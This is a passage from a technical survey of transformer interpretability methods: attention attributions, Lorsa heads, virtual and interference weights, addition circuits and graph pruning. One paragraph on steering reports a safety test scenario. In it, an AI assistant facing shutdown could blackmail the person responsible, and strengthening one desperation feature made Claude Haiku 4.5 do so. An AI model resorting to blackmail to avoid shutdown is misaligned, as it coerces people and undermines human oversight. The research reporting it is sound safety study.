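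The same heads respond to "18+5=23?" and to the false "18+6=23?". At "23", features for numbers five apart interact with the feature for "5" or "6" at the second number. Here too, the model seems to check a property of the sum without first computing the answer. It is still unknown how many kinds of statements these heads can check.

### Hierarchical attribution in GPT-2 small

A year earlier, Ge and colleagues had also started with what heads copy and then examined why they attend where they do. They replaced the MLP layers of GPT-2 small with transcoders and described the attention outputs with SAEs. With the attention patterns fixed, every edge is linear, as in an attribution graph. After finding the features that contribute to an output, they split the important attention scores into contributions from pairs of features and traced those features back through the graph.

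They also changed how the graph is pruned. The usual procedure computes the attribution of every node and then deletes nodes below a threshold. This can keep a node whose influence passes entirely through deleted nodes. Suppose a feature $p$ affects the output only through ten later features, each with an attribution of 0.05, so $p$ has an attribution of 0.5. With a threshold of 0.1, ordinary pruning removes the ten features and keeps $p$, which no longer has a route to the output. Hierarchical attribution applies the threshold during the backward pass. It stops the gradient at each of the ten features, so $p$ gets no attribution and is removed too.

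In a graph pruned like this, the output equals the sum of the attributions of the nodes without incoming edges, so one can score a circuit without running the model again. On 20 prompts, hierarchical attribution recovered more of the correct answer's logit than ordinary pruning did with the same number of nodes. The score describes the linear graph, though, and doesn't measure how removing the same features would affect the original model.

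Some of the circuits are simple. For example, one feature is active inside square brackets. An opening bracket activates it and a closing bracket suppresses it, mostly through one head in the second layer. That head attends to brackets regardless of the current token, mainly because of its bias. In text that repeats "WebM", a feature for "Web" at the query matches a feature for "the previous token is Web" at the key. This is much like the match between "Mary" and the token after "Mary" in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

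Features can show differences in how a model reaches an answer that a description in terms of heads would miss. GPT-2 small completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" with "Mary", and does the same when the prompt begins "When Mary and John". The same heads find the name in both prompts, but they use different features. With John first, they use a feature for a name that follows "and". With Mary first, that feature would point to John, so the heads rely on a feature for the person or thing a text is mainly about. The banana question shows that similar features can also have different effects through different heads, so a circuit has to specify both features and heads.

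### Rules for attention features

QK attributions explain one prompt at a time. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, tried to write down when a feature is active on any prompt. They trained an SAE with 2,048 features on the output of each head in GPT-2 small and described the output features with three kinds of rule:

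- Skip-gram rules: a Canadian city followed later by "speaks" promotes "English".
- Absence rules: "Montreal" followed later by "speaks" suppresses "English".
- Counting rules: the feature depends on how often something occurs, or on whether it occurs more often than something else.

The input dictionary has 24,576 features, which form about 604 million possible query-key pairs. For each output feature, the researchers picked the 100 key features that promote it most through the OV circuit. Then, for each key feature, they picked the 100 query features that attend to it most. They ranked the resulting 10,000 pairs by their weights, or by a gradient that measures how much each pair contributes on a small set of examples.

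About 100 skip-gram rules were enough to describe most features well, though results were worse in later layers. The test was fairly lenient because the rules only had to predict whether a feature was active, and the comparison was between passages where it was most active and random passages where it was inactive. Few of those random passages would have been similar enough to the passages that activated the feature to show that a rule was too broad.

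Absence rules describe how a token can weaken a feature by competing with other positions for attention. One feature in the first layer is active at the end of web addresses, where "com" attends to "://". The token "twitter" has a higher attention score with "com" than "://" does, and contributes slightly negatively to the feature. When "twitter" appears, it draws attention away from "://" and the feature weakens. Someone who looked only at passages that activate the feature would conclude that it detects web addresses and miss this exception. More than a quarter of the features in the first layer had at least one absence rule. To test these rules, Friedman and colleagues added distracting words to the beginning of passages. The more copies they added, the less active the features became.

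The search assumes that a head copies the same feature that attracts its attention. But in another model, heads attend to "Sally" in "Aunt Sally" because it is the name of an aunt, and they copy the name itself. Friedman and colleagues recognise this limit and add that an attention score may depend on several pairs of features at once. For example, one pair may raise the score while a pair of position features lowers it.

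### When several heads share one behaviour

All these methods treat the model's heads as the units of analysis, but heads may be no better suited to this than neurons. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang et al., 2025) uses the term attention superposition for the hypothesis that a layer contains more attention behaviours than heads, so that heads share behaviours and each takes part in several. The paper cites heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" but also help to form acronyms, and an earlier attempt to interpret GPT-2's heads that failed for more than 90% of them. If a behaviour is spread over several heads, the QK attributions of any one of them mix the causes of that behaviour with the causes of unrelated ones.

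He and colleagues therefore train a replacement for the whole attention layer, called Lorsa (low-rank sparse attention). Like a transcoder, it learns to predict the layer's output from its input. It has thousands of small heads, each of which reads one direction of the residual stream and writes one direction:

$$z_i=\sum_{j\le i}A_{ij}\,(w_v\cdot x_j),\qquad \text{output}_i=z_i\,w_o$$

At each token, only the heads with the largest $z_i$ contribute. Each $z_i$ is a sum over earlier tokens, so one can see directly which of those tokens activated the head.

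| | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads per layer | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa heads per layer | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Lorsa heads active per token | 64 | 128 |
| Parameters per layer, original | 2.25 million | 64 million |
| Parameters per layer, Lorsa | 18 million | 512 million |

About a quarter of the learned Lorsa heads correspond to behaviours that the original model spreads over several heads. One of them predicts "you" when "you" has followed the current word before, and two original heads contribute to it almost equally. In Llama-3.1-8B, three Lorsa heads fetch the first number in "36+62=". One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so 36 is the only number all three respond to. In an automated interpretability test, Lorsa beat SAEs of the same size in 6 of 24 comparisons and lost in 3,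 with no significant difference in the rest.

Lorsa simplifies what heads copy more than where they attend. Its predictions became much worse when He and colleagues gave the QK circuits fewer dimensions, so they kept the original size and let groups of 64 or 128 heads share one QK circuit. A Lorsa head therefore still doesn't have its own attention pattern. Most of the heads are also inactive, and Lorsa still can't capture behaviours spread over several layers. Its errors resemble those of SAEs trained on the same layer, which suggests that both miss some of the same structure.

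Public circuit-tracing tools began to support a version of this approach in 2026. In April, Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that Neuronpedia could generate graphs for Qwen3-1.7B with both Lorsa heads and transcoder features as nodes. OpenMOSS, He and Ge's group at Fudan University, built the underlying "complete replacement model". Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* provides the model's dictionaries, which contain about 16,000 Lorsa heads per layer, 64 of them active at each token.

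For each Lorsa node, the tool lists the pairs of features that contribute most to the attention score, and each feature's marginal contribution, which is its total over all its partners. Marginal contributions reduce 10,000 pairs to 200 numbers, but they don't show which query features matched which key features. In the "Mary Sue" table, they are 2.6 and 1.05 for the query features and 2.25 and 1.4 for the key features. A reader couldn't tell from these four numbers that the "Mary" query feature matched the key feature for the token after "Mary" and not the one for the name of an aunt.

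## Can the connections be read from the weights once for all prompts?

Attribution graphs and QK attributions explain what a model did on one prompt. Each new prompt needs a new analysis, and no number of graphs can show what the model would do on an untried prompt. The weights are the same for every prompt, so if researchers could read the connections between features from the weights alone, they would have a single description of the computation that covers all inputs, as a program's source code does.

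Transcoders go part of the way. A feature's influence through attention heads or through other features varies with the prompt, but its route through the residual stream alone has a fixed strength, the virtual weight. For a feature $s$ and a later feature $t$ of a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), Ameisen and colleagues compute it as

$$V_{st}=\Big(\sum_{\ell_s\le\ell<\ell_t}d_s^{\,\ell}\Big)\cdot e_t$$

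which is the inner product of everything $s$ writes before the layer of $t$ with the encoder vector of $t$.

### Weights between features that have nothing to do with each other

Suppose a model stores three features as unit vectors in a plane, 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). A later layer has learned only to detect each feature, so its encoder vectors are the same three vectors. The virtual weight from each feature to its own detector is 1, and the weight to each of the other two detectors is −0.5, the cosine of 120 degrees.

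These weights contain six inhibitory connections, each half as strong as the useful ones, even though the model learned nothing about how the features relate. The connections exist only because three directions can't all be at right angles in a plane. They may also never affect the output. If only the first feature is active, with value 1, the other two detectors receive −0.5, which the ReLU turns into zero, the same value they would output without the connections.

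Some virtual weights are irrelevant or even harmful to the model's behaviour. Researchers call them interference weights, and in a table of virtual weights they look like any other connection. The largest CLT for the 18-layer model has 10 million features, which form roughly 47 trillion pairs in different layers, all connected through the shared residual stream. When Ameisen and colleagues listed the largest virtual weights of a feature that promotes the names of games, many of the connected features had no clear relation to games. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many pairs of features with a virtual weight between them were never active together across millions of tokens.

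In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) reproduced the problem in networks for which they knew the right answer. The first network compresses 100 features into 20 dimensions and then recovers them. Because its task is to copy each feature, only 100 of the 10,000 weights between features are useful. They trained the network twice from different random starts. The useful weights were clearly positive both times, but the interference weights in one run were unrelated to those in the other.

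A second network, designed to be more like a real language model, had 128 features in 16 dimensions and a more complicated set of connections to learn. Its useful and interference weights overlapped strongly in size, so discarding all weights below some size would remove useful connections and keep interference.

The toy models also show more than one way to define interference. It could be the difference between a model's actual weights and the ideal weights it would have if every feature had its own dimension, or it could be the weights whose removal doesn't increase the model's loss. Both definitions take a lot of computation to apply, because $n$ features have about $n^2$ weights to optimise or test.

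Olah and colleagues call their results very preliminary, but think interference may be the main obstacle to a global account of a model. Their team studied attribution graphs primarily to avoid it. They also suspect that safety research can mostly ignore interference weights, though they aren't fully convinced. These weights are really in the model, and one hypothesis is that they help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail.

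### Correcting the weights with activation statistics

A cheap way to reduce interference is to record which features are active together on real text. The expected residual attribution (ERA) from feature $i$ to feature $j$ is

$$V^{\text{ERA}}_{ij}=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf 1(a_j>0)\,a_i\big]\,V_{ij}$$

The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over many tokens, and the indicator $\mathbf 1(a_j>0)$ is 1 when $j$ is active and 0 otherwise. ERA is therefore the average contribution that $i$ makes to $j$ through the residual stream, counting only tokens on which $j$ is active. If the two features are never active together, ERA is zero no matter how large the virtual weight is.

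Features often have less consistent meanings when they are weakly active. The target-weighted form, TWERA, therefore gives more weight to tokens on which the target is strongly active:

$$V^{\text{TWERA}}_{ij}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_j\,a_i]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\,V_{ij}$$

In the following invented example, the target feature is active on 1% of tokens, always with activation 1.

| Source | Virtual weight | Source's activation when the target is active | ERA | TWERA |
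|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | always 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 2 on half of the tokens | 0.003 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.02 | always 20 | 0.004 | 0.4 |
| D | −0.9 | always 0, because D suppresses the target | 0 | 0 |

Both measures correctly discard A, which has a large weight but never contributes. They also rank C above B because C is so active, even though C's virtual weight is 15 times smaller. Ameisen and colleagues found many such cases of extremely small virtual weights with high TWERA. The statistics therefore remove interference and also change which connections look important.

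The measures miss inhibition, as source D shows. If D reliably switches the target off, the two are never active together, so their connection scores zero, just as interference does. For this reason, the features for known people that suppress the "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku could be missing from a TWERA ranking.

TWERA still helped with the feature for names of games. Many more of the feature's top connections made sense, and the sensible ones from the original list, such as a feature for ultimate frisbee, remained. But the ranking no longer comes from the weights alone. *Circuit Insights* objects that it depends on the dataset used to collect the statistics.

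An experiment on image models suggests that the weights and the statistics each contribute information. Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, trained CLTs on three vision transformers and multiplied each virtual weight by how often its two features were active together. For each of 50 image classes, they found the ten earlier features with the strongest connections, replaced their activations with average values, and measured how often the model still classified images correctly. They repeated this with features chosen by the virtual weights alone, by joint activity alone, and at random.

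| Features removed | CLIP | DINO | Supervised ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 76% | 70% |
| Random | 66% | 73% | 66% |
| By virtual weight | 48% | 67% | 60% |
| By joint activity | 50% | 72% | 62% |
| By both combined | 22% | 62% | 44% |

For CLIP and the supervised model, the combined measure clearly identifies more important features. The difference for DINO is too small to mean much, because removing random features changed CLIP's accuracy by six points. Chen and colleagues removed whole features, so the experiment is also better evidence of which features matter than of whether particular connections are right.

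### How a model adds 36 and 59

Another way to reduce interference is to study only the features that a model uses for one kind of task. Ameisen and colleagues did this for addition problems with two numbers below 100. They began with one prompt, "calc: 36+59=", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "95", and then extended the analysis to all 10,000 problems.

To find out what each feature does, they recorded its activation at the equals sign for every pair of numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted the results on a 100-by-100 grid. A feature for sums near 92 appears as a diagonal band, while a feature for a first number ending in 6 appears as evenly spaced stripes. The grid describes the feature completely on this set of problems, so nobody has to guess its meaning from examples.

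The features fall into three types:

- Operand features respond to one of the two numbers, for instance to a number ending in 6 or a number near 30.
- Lookup-table features respond to a combination, such as one number ending in 6 and the other in 9.
- Sum features respond to a property of the result, such as a sum that ends in 5 or is close to 92.

In the attribution graph for 36+59, one path computes the last digit. Features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate the lookup-table feature for that pair, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Other paths estimate the sum with varying precision. A number that ends in 5 and is close to 92 is most likely 95, and the paths feed into features for that result.

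### Why the lookup tables are necessary

The lookup-table features may seem redundant, since operand features could activate sum features directly. But a feature can't detect a sum in one step. Before its threshold, its input is a sum of contributions from the first number, the second number and a constant:

$$h(a,b)=u(a)+v(b)+c$$

It follows that

$$h(1,4)+h(2,3)=h(1,3)+h(2,4)$$

because both sides contain $u(1)$, $u(2)$, $v(3)$, $v(4)$ and two copies of $c$. Suppose a feature for "the sum is 5" has a threshold of zero and is active for both 1+4 and 2+3. The left side is then positive, so at least one term on the right must be positive too. The feature must therefore also be active for 1+3 or 2+4, although neither of these equals 5. Ameisen and colleagues call this the parallelogram constraint, since the four problems form the corners of a parallelogram on the grid.

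A lookup-table feature satisfies the constraint. Let $u(a)$ be 1 if the first number ends in 6, let $v(b)$ be 1 if the second ends in 9, and let both be 0 otherwise. With $c$ set to −1.5, the input is 0.5 when both conditions hold and negative otherwise. The feature is active for 36+59 and 16+29, and also for 36+29 and 16+59. All four sums end in 5. A later feature for "the sum ends in 5" can then add the outputs of ten lookup-table features, one for each pair of last digits that gives a 5. A model built from such units needs two steps, both of which appear in the graph.

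The researchers tested the graph by suppressing groups of features, setting them to the negative of their normal values. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 weakened the whole last-digit path but hardly changed the features for the size of the sum. The model then answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9+9, as if it had used the 9 twice. This match could be a coincidence, because suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, whereas 6+6 would give a last digit of 2. Suppressing the features for the numbers' approximate size weakened the size paths and left the last-digit path unchanged.

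### From one problem to 10,000

To get a graph for all the problems, the researchers kept only the features that were active on at least 10 of the 10,000 prompts and looked at the virtual weights between them. Most of the connections made sense even though the researchers didn't adjust the weights with ERA or TWERA. Operand features connect to lookup-table features, which connect to sum features, as in the graph for 36+59. The lookup-table feature for 6 and 9 also directly promotes answers that end in 5. Almost no feature represents the complete answer until the last layers.

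The restriction helped because it removed most opportunities for interference. The 2,931 features that were prominent on these problems in the 18-layer model form at most about 4.3 million pairs, compared with some 47 trillion for the whole dictionary, and features for unrelated subjects are excluded. The grids also helped, because anyone can check whether a connection from "6 and 9" to "ends in 5" is sensible arithmetic. There is no such standard for connections between features for ordinary text.

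The result covers every problem of one type, but someone had to choose the type in advance and be able to list its prompts. It also includes only direct connections through the residual stream, so it doesn't show how attention brings the two numbers to the equals sign. CLT features may not be the simplest units for describing the computation, either. Ameisen and colleagues mention concurrent work that found periodic representations of numbers, with separate components for remainders after division by 2, 5, 10 and 100. Some CLT features fit that description, but others, such as those for numbers that start with a particular digit, don't.

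### Every connection in a tiny model

In larger domains, researchers can't tell from arithmetic which weights are useful. So in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) measured how individual weights affect a model's predictions. Their transformer has one layer, four attention heads, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and about 2.9 million parameters. It has no normalisation, so every path from one unit to another is a fixed product of matrices. They replaced the MLP layer with a transcoder of 4,096 features and wrote out all the virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and output logits, including those in the QK and OV circuits.

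This produced about 331 million weights, more than 100 times the number of parameters. The direct connections from the 5,120 inputs (tokens and positions) to the 4,096 output logits account for 21 million of them, and the connections through attention need a separate table for each head.

Turner and colleagues ask two questions about each weight. Its effectiveness is how much it changes the model's output probabilities. If $a$ is the list of contributions the weight makes to the logits and $p$ the output probabilities, then

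$$\text{effectiveness}=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}_p(a)\big]$$

This approximates the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ, between the outputs with and without the weight. For a weight $w$ that leads to a single logit $j$ from a source with activation $s$, it becomes

$$\tfrac12\,w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[s^2\,p_j(1-p_j)\big]$$

Suppose the source has activation 1 on 1% of tokens and 0 on the rest. A weight of 1 to an output token with probability 0.2 has an effectiveness of 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.16 = 0.0008. A weight of 3 to a token with probability one in a million has an effectiveness of about 0.00000005. The second weight is three times as large but has almost no effect, because the rest of the model makes its token very unlikely.

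A weight's helpfulness is the average increase in loss when the researchers remove it, so harmful weights have negative helpfulness. Suppose a weight adds 1 to the logit of some token, raising its probability from 8.4% to 20%. Removing the weight increases the loss by 0.865 if that token is the correct next token and lowers it by 0.135 if it isn't. In such contexts, the weight is helpful on average only if the token is correct more than 13.5% of the time. Most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others, so reliable estimates require a lot of text. The researchers used a billion tokens for each random sample of weights.

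### A large weight that only does harm

The training data includes academic titles in capitals, and the model can complete "ACETYLCHOLIN" with "E". The last input token here is "IN", and its largest virtual weight to any output favors "utions". In the training data, "utions" never follows "IN", so whenever this weight changes the output, it makes the prediction worse. The weight is about a thousand times less effective than the token's most effective weights because other paths in the model outweigh it.

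When the researchers sorted the weights of "IN" by effectiveness instead of size, "T" came first and "E" second, and all the top tokens were plausible continuations in capitals. Both ends of the connection are tokens, whose meaning is known, so the strange weight can't be the result of a badly trained dictionary.

Some large weights are helpful. For example, a feature for Chinese text has helpful weights to the Chinese full stop and to the bytes that begin Chinese characters, and these are its largest. Sorting connections by effectiveness solves only part of the problem. For a feature that responds to the ends of words in European languages, sorting moves irrelevant connections to Arabic script down the list but leaves helpful and harmful weights mixed near the top.

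Effectiveness can also reveal inhibition, because Turner and colleagues recompute a feature's activation without each weight and so also count cases in which removing the weight would switch the feature on. For example, one feature is active on newlines in blocks of code. Its largest positive weights come from token positions, but these are unimportant because position also reaches the feature through attention, with an almost exactly opposite effect. The most effective weights include strong negative ones from other whitespace tokens. In code, attention sends similar input to newlines and other whitespace, and the negative weights keep the feature from activating on the other whitespace.

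### How many of the weights can go

Across the whole model, nearly all of the most effective weights are helpful. In each group of weights, the most effective helpful weight has at least ten times the effect of any harmful one. The researchers therefore removed weights in order, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss in nats, the unit based on natural logarithms. The full model has a loss of 3.38 nats per token on test data. Removing 70% of the weights added about 0.01 nats, and removing 85% added 0.07. Removing the smallest weights instead increased the loss much more.

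But 15% of 331 million is still about 50 million weights, for a one-layer model that can barely write. When the team kept only 1%, roughly as many weights as the original model has parameters, performance suffered badly. A better filter might not help much, because so many weights are useful. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had positive mean helpfulness. The share is still tens of per cent if one counts only weights whose helpfulness differs from zero by a statistically significant amount.

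Turner and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is the basis, the set of units between which they measure connections. Suppose that any of 1,000 tokens that end words can precede any of 1,000 tokens that begin words. Expressing this rule as connections between individual tokens takes a million weights, all of them helpful. With one unit for "a word has ended" and another for "a word begins", it takes about 2,000. A method that deletes weights one at a time can't find the shorter description because it can't introduce new units.

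One of their own estimates, however, suggests that a small share of the weights might be enough. Most of the helpful weights help very little, and in the sample, 2.43% of all weights accounted for 90% of the total helpfulness. That would be about 8 million weights, less than three times the number of parameters in the original model, and each might have a clear meaning. Keeping 99% of the helpfulness would take 13.6% of the weights. These figures assume that the effects of removing many weights simply add up, which they may not. Finding the right 2.43% would also require measuring the helpfulness of every weight, which takes a lot of computation even for this model.

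The exact shares may not carry over to other models. The transformer was still improving when training stopped after about 98 million tokens, and some of the transcoder's features have several meanings. Other researchers try to avoid the problem by training models or dictionaries with few connections.

### Interpreting single features from their weights

Even without a global circuit, weights can help label individual features. *Circuit Insights* introduces WeightLens, which labels transcoder features without using a language model to write the descriptions or a dataset. It multiplies a feature's encoder vector by the embedding of every token and keeps the tokens whose scores are at least 4 standard deviations from the mean. It also finds earlier features with unusually strong virtual weights to the feature and adds the tokens from their labels. Finally, it runs the model on these candidate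 tokens and keeps only those that activate the feature.

This last step matters because the "utions" weight was the largest for its token and still useless. The method has no such check for the tokens that a feature promotes in the output, and the paper warns that this part of the description may be noisy.

WeightLens found a description for 58.8% of the features in GPT-2 small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama 3.2 1B. Texts written to match these descriptions activated the features at least as reliably as texts based on ordinary labels. The ordinary labels covered more of what activates a feature, since many features also depend on context. In Gemma and Llama, the method worked least well in the middle layers.

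For features that depend on context, the paper introduces CircuitLens, which combines weights with activations. It calculates which earlier tokens contributed to a feature through attention, hides the rest of the passage, and groups passages in which the same features and heads contributed. One feature in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B is active on a confusing variety of words. Its contributing tokens include "the", "this", "former" and "latter", as well as earlier mentions of the same thing, which shows that the feature responds to references to something already mentioned. CircuitLens still needs text and a language model, but its descriptions from 24 million tokens were competitive with those from other methods that used 2.3 billion.

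*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) applies a similar idea to SAE features in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. The researchers compare each feature's encoder vector with the token embeddings, and its decoder vector with the output tokens and with the query and key matrices of the next attention layer. They count a feature as semantic if the ten output tokens it promotes most are similar in spelling and meaning and its effect concentrates on a few tokens. On average, about a quarter of the features in each layer of Gemma 2 meet these criteria, with more in the first and last layers than in the middle. The share depends on thresholds the researchers chose by inspection.

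Features that don't promote a recognisable set of tokens may still have a clear role in attention. Liu and Deng used the weights to identify features that should strongly affect where the next layer attends, then removed them on the prompts that activated them most. Removing features that should matter at the query typically changed attention 43 to 2,161 times as much as removing comparable features, depending on the layer and model. For features that should matter at the key, the change was 9 to 37 times that of comparable features. Because the effects should be easiest to see on these prompts, the results show that the features can affect attention as predicted, but not how often they do.

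### Connections that predict the effect of steering

Weights can also distinguish features that look the same by other measures. Goel, Kauvar and Turner described two features of a Claude model in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026). Both activate on the word "green" and promote tokens related to green. When the model was asked for the color of grass, suppressing one feature changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect.

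Their strongest connections to later features, ranked by TWERA, explain the difference. The feature that affects the answer connects to features for naming colors, including one that promotes the word "green". The other connects to features for the hexadecimal color codes used in web design, so the researchers predicted that suppressing it would change the answer to a question about those codes. When they asked for the hex value of green and suppressed this feature, the answer changed from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue.

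They then assembled ten groups of three to five similar features. In each group, only one feature affected the answer to a given prompt, and Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features by how likely they were to have this effect. A score of 0 means that it always put the right feature first, and random guessing would give 0.5 on average. With only the passages that activate each feature most, the score was 0.457, barely better than chance. Adding the output tokens each feature promotes improved it to 0.446, and adding the later features instead improved it to 0.381. With all three kinds of information, the score was 0.355. Adding the later features helped more than adding the output tokens, but ten groups are a small sample, and the rankings are still often wrong.

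The same approach helped the researchers choose among several features related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5. In a test scenario, an AI assistant learns that someone plans to shut it down, and it could blackmail that person. The model usually recognises the scenario as a test and refuses to take part. Most of the features connect to later features for talking about desperation, and only one has connections that suggest acting on it. Only that feature made the model resort to blackmail when strengthened.

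## How can a large graph of features be reduced to an account a person can follow?

Ameisen and colleagues make an attribution graph with millions of edges readable in two steps, both of which discard information. They first prune the nodes and edges that contribute little to the output. With their default settings, this typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so they then group features with similar roles and draw a diagram of the groups.

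### Ranking nodes by their influence

A feature can matter without having a strong edge to the output, because it may act through other features. The pruning algorithm therefore adds up each node's effects along all paths:

1. Replace every edge weight with its absolute value.
2. Divide the edges into each node by their sum, so that they add up to 1. In the resulting matrix $A$, the entry $A_{ts}$ is the share of node $t$'s input that comes from node $s$.
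3. Define the strength of a path as the product of the shares along it, and sum over all paths. $A$ contains the paths with one edge, $A^2$ those with two, and so on, which gives the influence matrix

$$B=A+A^2+A^3+\dots=(I-A)^{-1}-I$$

4. Read each node's influence on the output from $B$. If the graph has several likely output tokens, average over them, weighted by their probabilities.
5. Sort the nodes by influence and keep those at the top of the list that together account for 80% of the total.

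The algorithm then prunes the edges between the remaining nodes. It scores each edge by its share times the influence of the node it leads to, and keeps the highest-scoring edges that together account for 98% of the total score.

Take a graph with a token $t$, two features $p$ and $q$, and an output $o$:

| Edge | Weight | Share of the target's input |
|---|---|---|
| $t \to p$ | 2 | 1 |
| $t \to q$ | −1 | 0.25 |
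| $p \to q$ | 3 | 0.75 |
| $p \to o$ | −1 | 0.2 |
| $q \to o$ | 4 | 0.8 |

The influence of $q$ is 0.8. The influence of $p$ is also 0.8, with 0.2 from its direct edge and 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6 through $q$. The two are equal even though the direct edge of $p$ is only a quarter as strong as that of $q$. The token has an influence of 1 because every path in this graph starts there.

To check the ranking, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts. Influence best predicted the resulting change in the model's output, followed by the direct edges and then the features' activations.

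### What a pruned graph still explains

Two scores measure how much of the computation a graph accounts for. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens instead of to error nodes. The completeness score is the share of each node's input that comes from features and tokens instead of errors, averaged over all nodes and weighted by their influence. In a pruned graph, the deleted nodes count as errors.

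The four-node graph has no errors, so its replacement and completeness scores are both 1. If someone deletes $p$ because its direct edge is weak, the only remaining path from the token runs through $q$ and has a strength of 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2, so the replacement score falls to 0.2. The completeness score is a weighted average of the share of input each remaining node keeps. The output keeps 0.8 of its input, from $q$, and $q$ keeps 0.25 of its input, from the token. With weights of 1 for the output and 0.8 for $q$, the score is (1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.25) / 1.8 = 0.56. The replacement score is stricter because a single missing node breaks every path through it.

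The same difference appears in real graphs. The 18-layer model completes "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone". The graph built for this prompt with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) has a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. With per-layer transcoders, completeness is almost the same, at 0.78, but the replacement score is only 0.37.

Ameisen and colleagues give the cost of pruning for one prompt, "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG":

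| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

A person could read 27 nodes in one sitting, but by this measure those nodes leave over 40% of the inputs unexplained. Completeness falls steadily as nodes are pruned, with no obvious place to stop, and the researchers describe their thresholds as arbitrary.

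Another way to get a smaller graph is to train a sparser transcoder, which has fewer active features per token. In tests on GPT-2, Lindsey and colleagues found that combining sparser training with pruning works best. They recommend training with about five to ten times as many active features per token as the final graph should have, then pruning the extra ones. For a graph with 20 features per token, the transcoder would be trained with 100 to 200.

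### What the ranking can miss

Taking absolute values hides whether effects cancel. Suppose a feature receives +10 from $u$, −10 from $v$ and +1 from $w$, and is active because the total is 1. Their shares of the total absolute input are 48%, 48% and 5%. Pruning would keep $u$ and $v$, which cancel, and might delete $w$, without which the feature would be inactive. Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative weights to zero as an alternative, but that would ignore inhibition.

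The ranking also scores nodes one at a time, so it can undervalue features that matter only in combination. In *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*, Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026) try to keep such features. They use attribution patching to score each feature at each token, adding up its estimated effects through all the layers it writes to. On each prompt, they keep the $K$ scores with the largest absolute values.

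They then measure the synergy between pairs of features:

$$\mathrm{Syn}(f,g)=M(\{f,g\})-M(\{f\})-M(\{g\})$$

where $M$ is how much of the behaviour a set of features recovers. In the river bank example, neither feature does anything alone and together they produce 0.2, so their synergy is 0.2. If each feature could produce the full 0.2 on its own and adding the other changed nothing, the synergy would be −0.2, a sign of redundancy.

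Measuring every pair would take too long, so the method tests only features near the cutoff, each with a sample of eight features that are safely above it. A feature moves up the ranking if its median synergy is positive but doesn't move down if it is negative, so near-duplicates can still use up part of the budget. The method also doesn't test for effects that require three features.

Chen and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B with two tasks. One was to complete sentences like "Elon gave the model to" with the right name. The table shows the KL divergence on this task between the original model's output and that of the replacement model with only the kept features, where lower is better.

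| How features are chosen | Llama, $K$=50 | Llama, $K$=100 | Llama, $K$=200 | Gemma, $K$=50 | Gemma, $K$=100 | Gemma, $K$=200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of activation | 1.59 | 1.52 | 1.32 | 1.29 | 1.25 | 1.18 |
| Patching one feature at a time | 1.26 | 1.24 | 1.22 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Attribution score | 1.33 | 1.13 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| Attribution score and synergy | 1.22 | 1.12 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.52 |

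With synergy, 50 features do about as well as 75 chosen by attribution alone. Chen and colleagues say this cuts the cost of labelling features by a third. The saving may differ, because $K$ is the number of features on one prompt, while the cost depends on the number of distinct features across all prompts. The gain from synergy almost vanishes at 100 features, and it is smaller on the other task, which concerns documentation in computer code. On that task, synergy lowered the divergence at 50 features from 0.78 to 0.74 for Llama and from 0.41 to 0.40 for Gemma.

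Joint effects therefore seem to matter most for very small graphs, which are also the ones people can read. But these graphs explain little of a model's behavior. At 50 features, the circuits for the names task recovered 30% of Llama's preference for the right name and 34% of Gemma's.

The row for patching one feature at a time shows the opposite problem, redundancy. This method replaces each feature's activation and runs the model, so it measures effects rather than estimating them, yet it hardly improves as the budget grows. On average, only about 185 features in Gemma and 255 in Llama had any effect when replaced alone, because other features compensated for the change, so the method could not rank the rest.

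However, most active features seem to be dispensable for a given output. Chen and colleagues needed about 4,000 randomly selected active features to match the 100 with the highest attribution scores.

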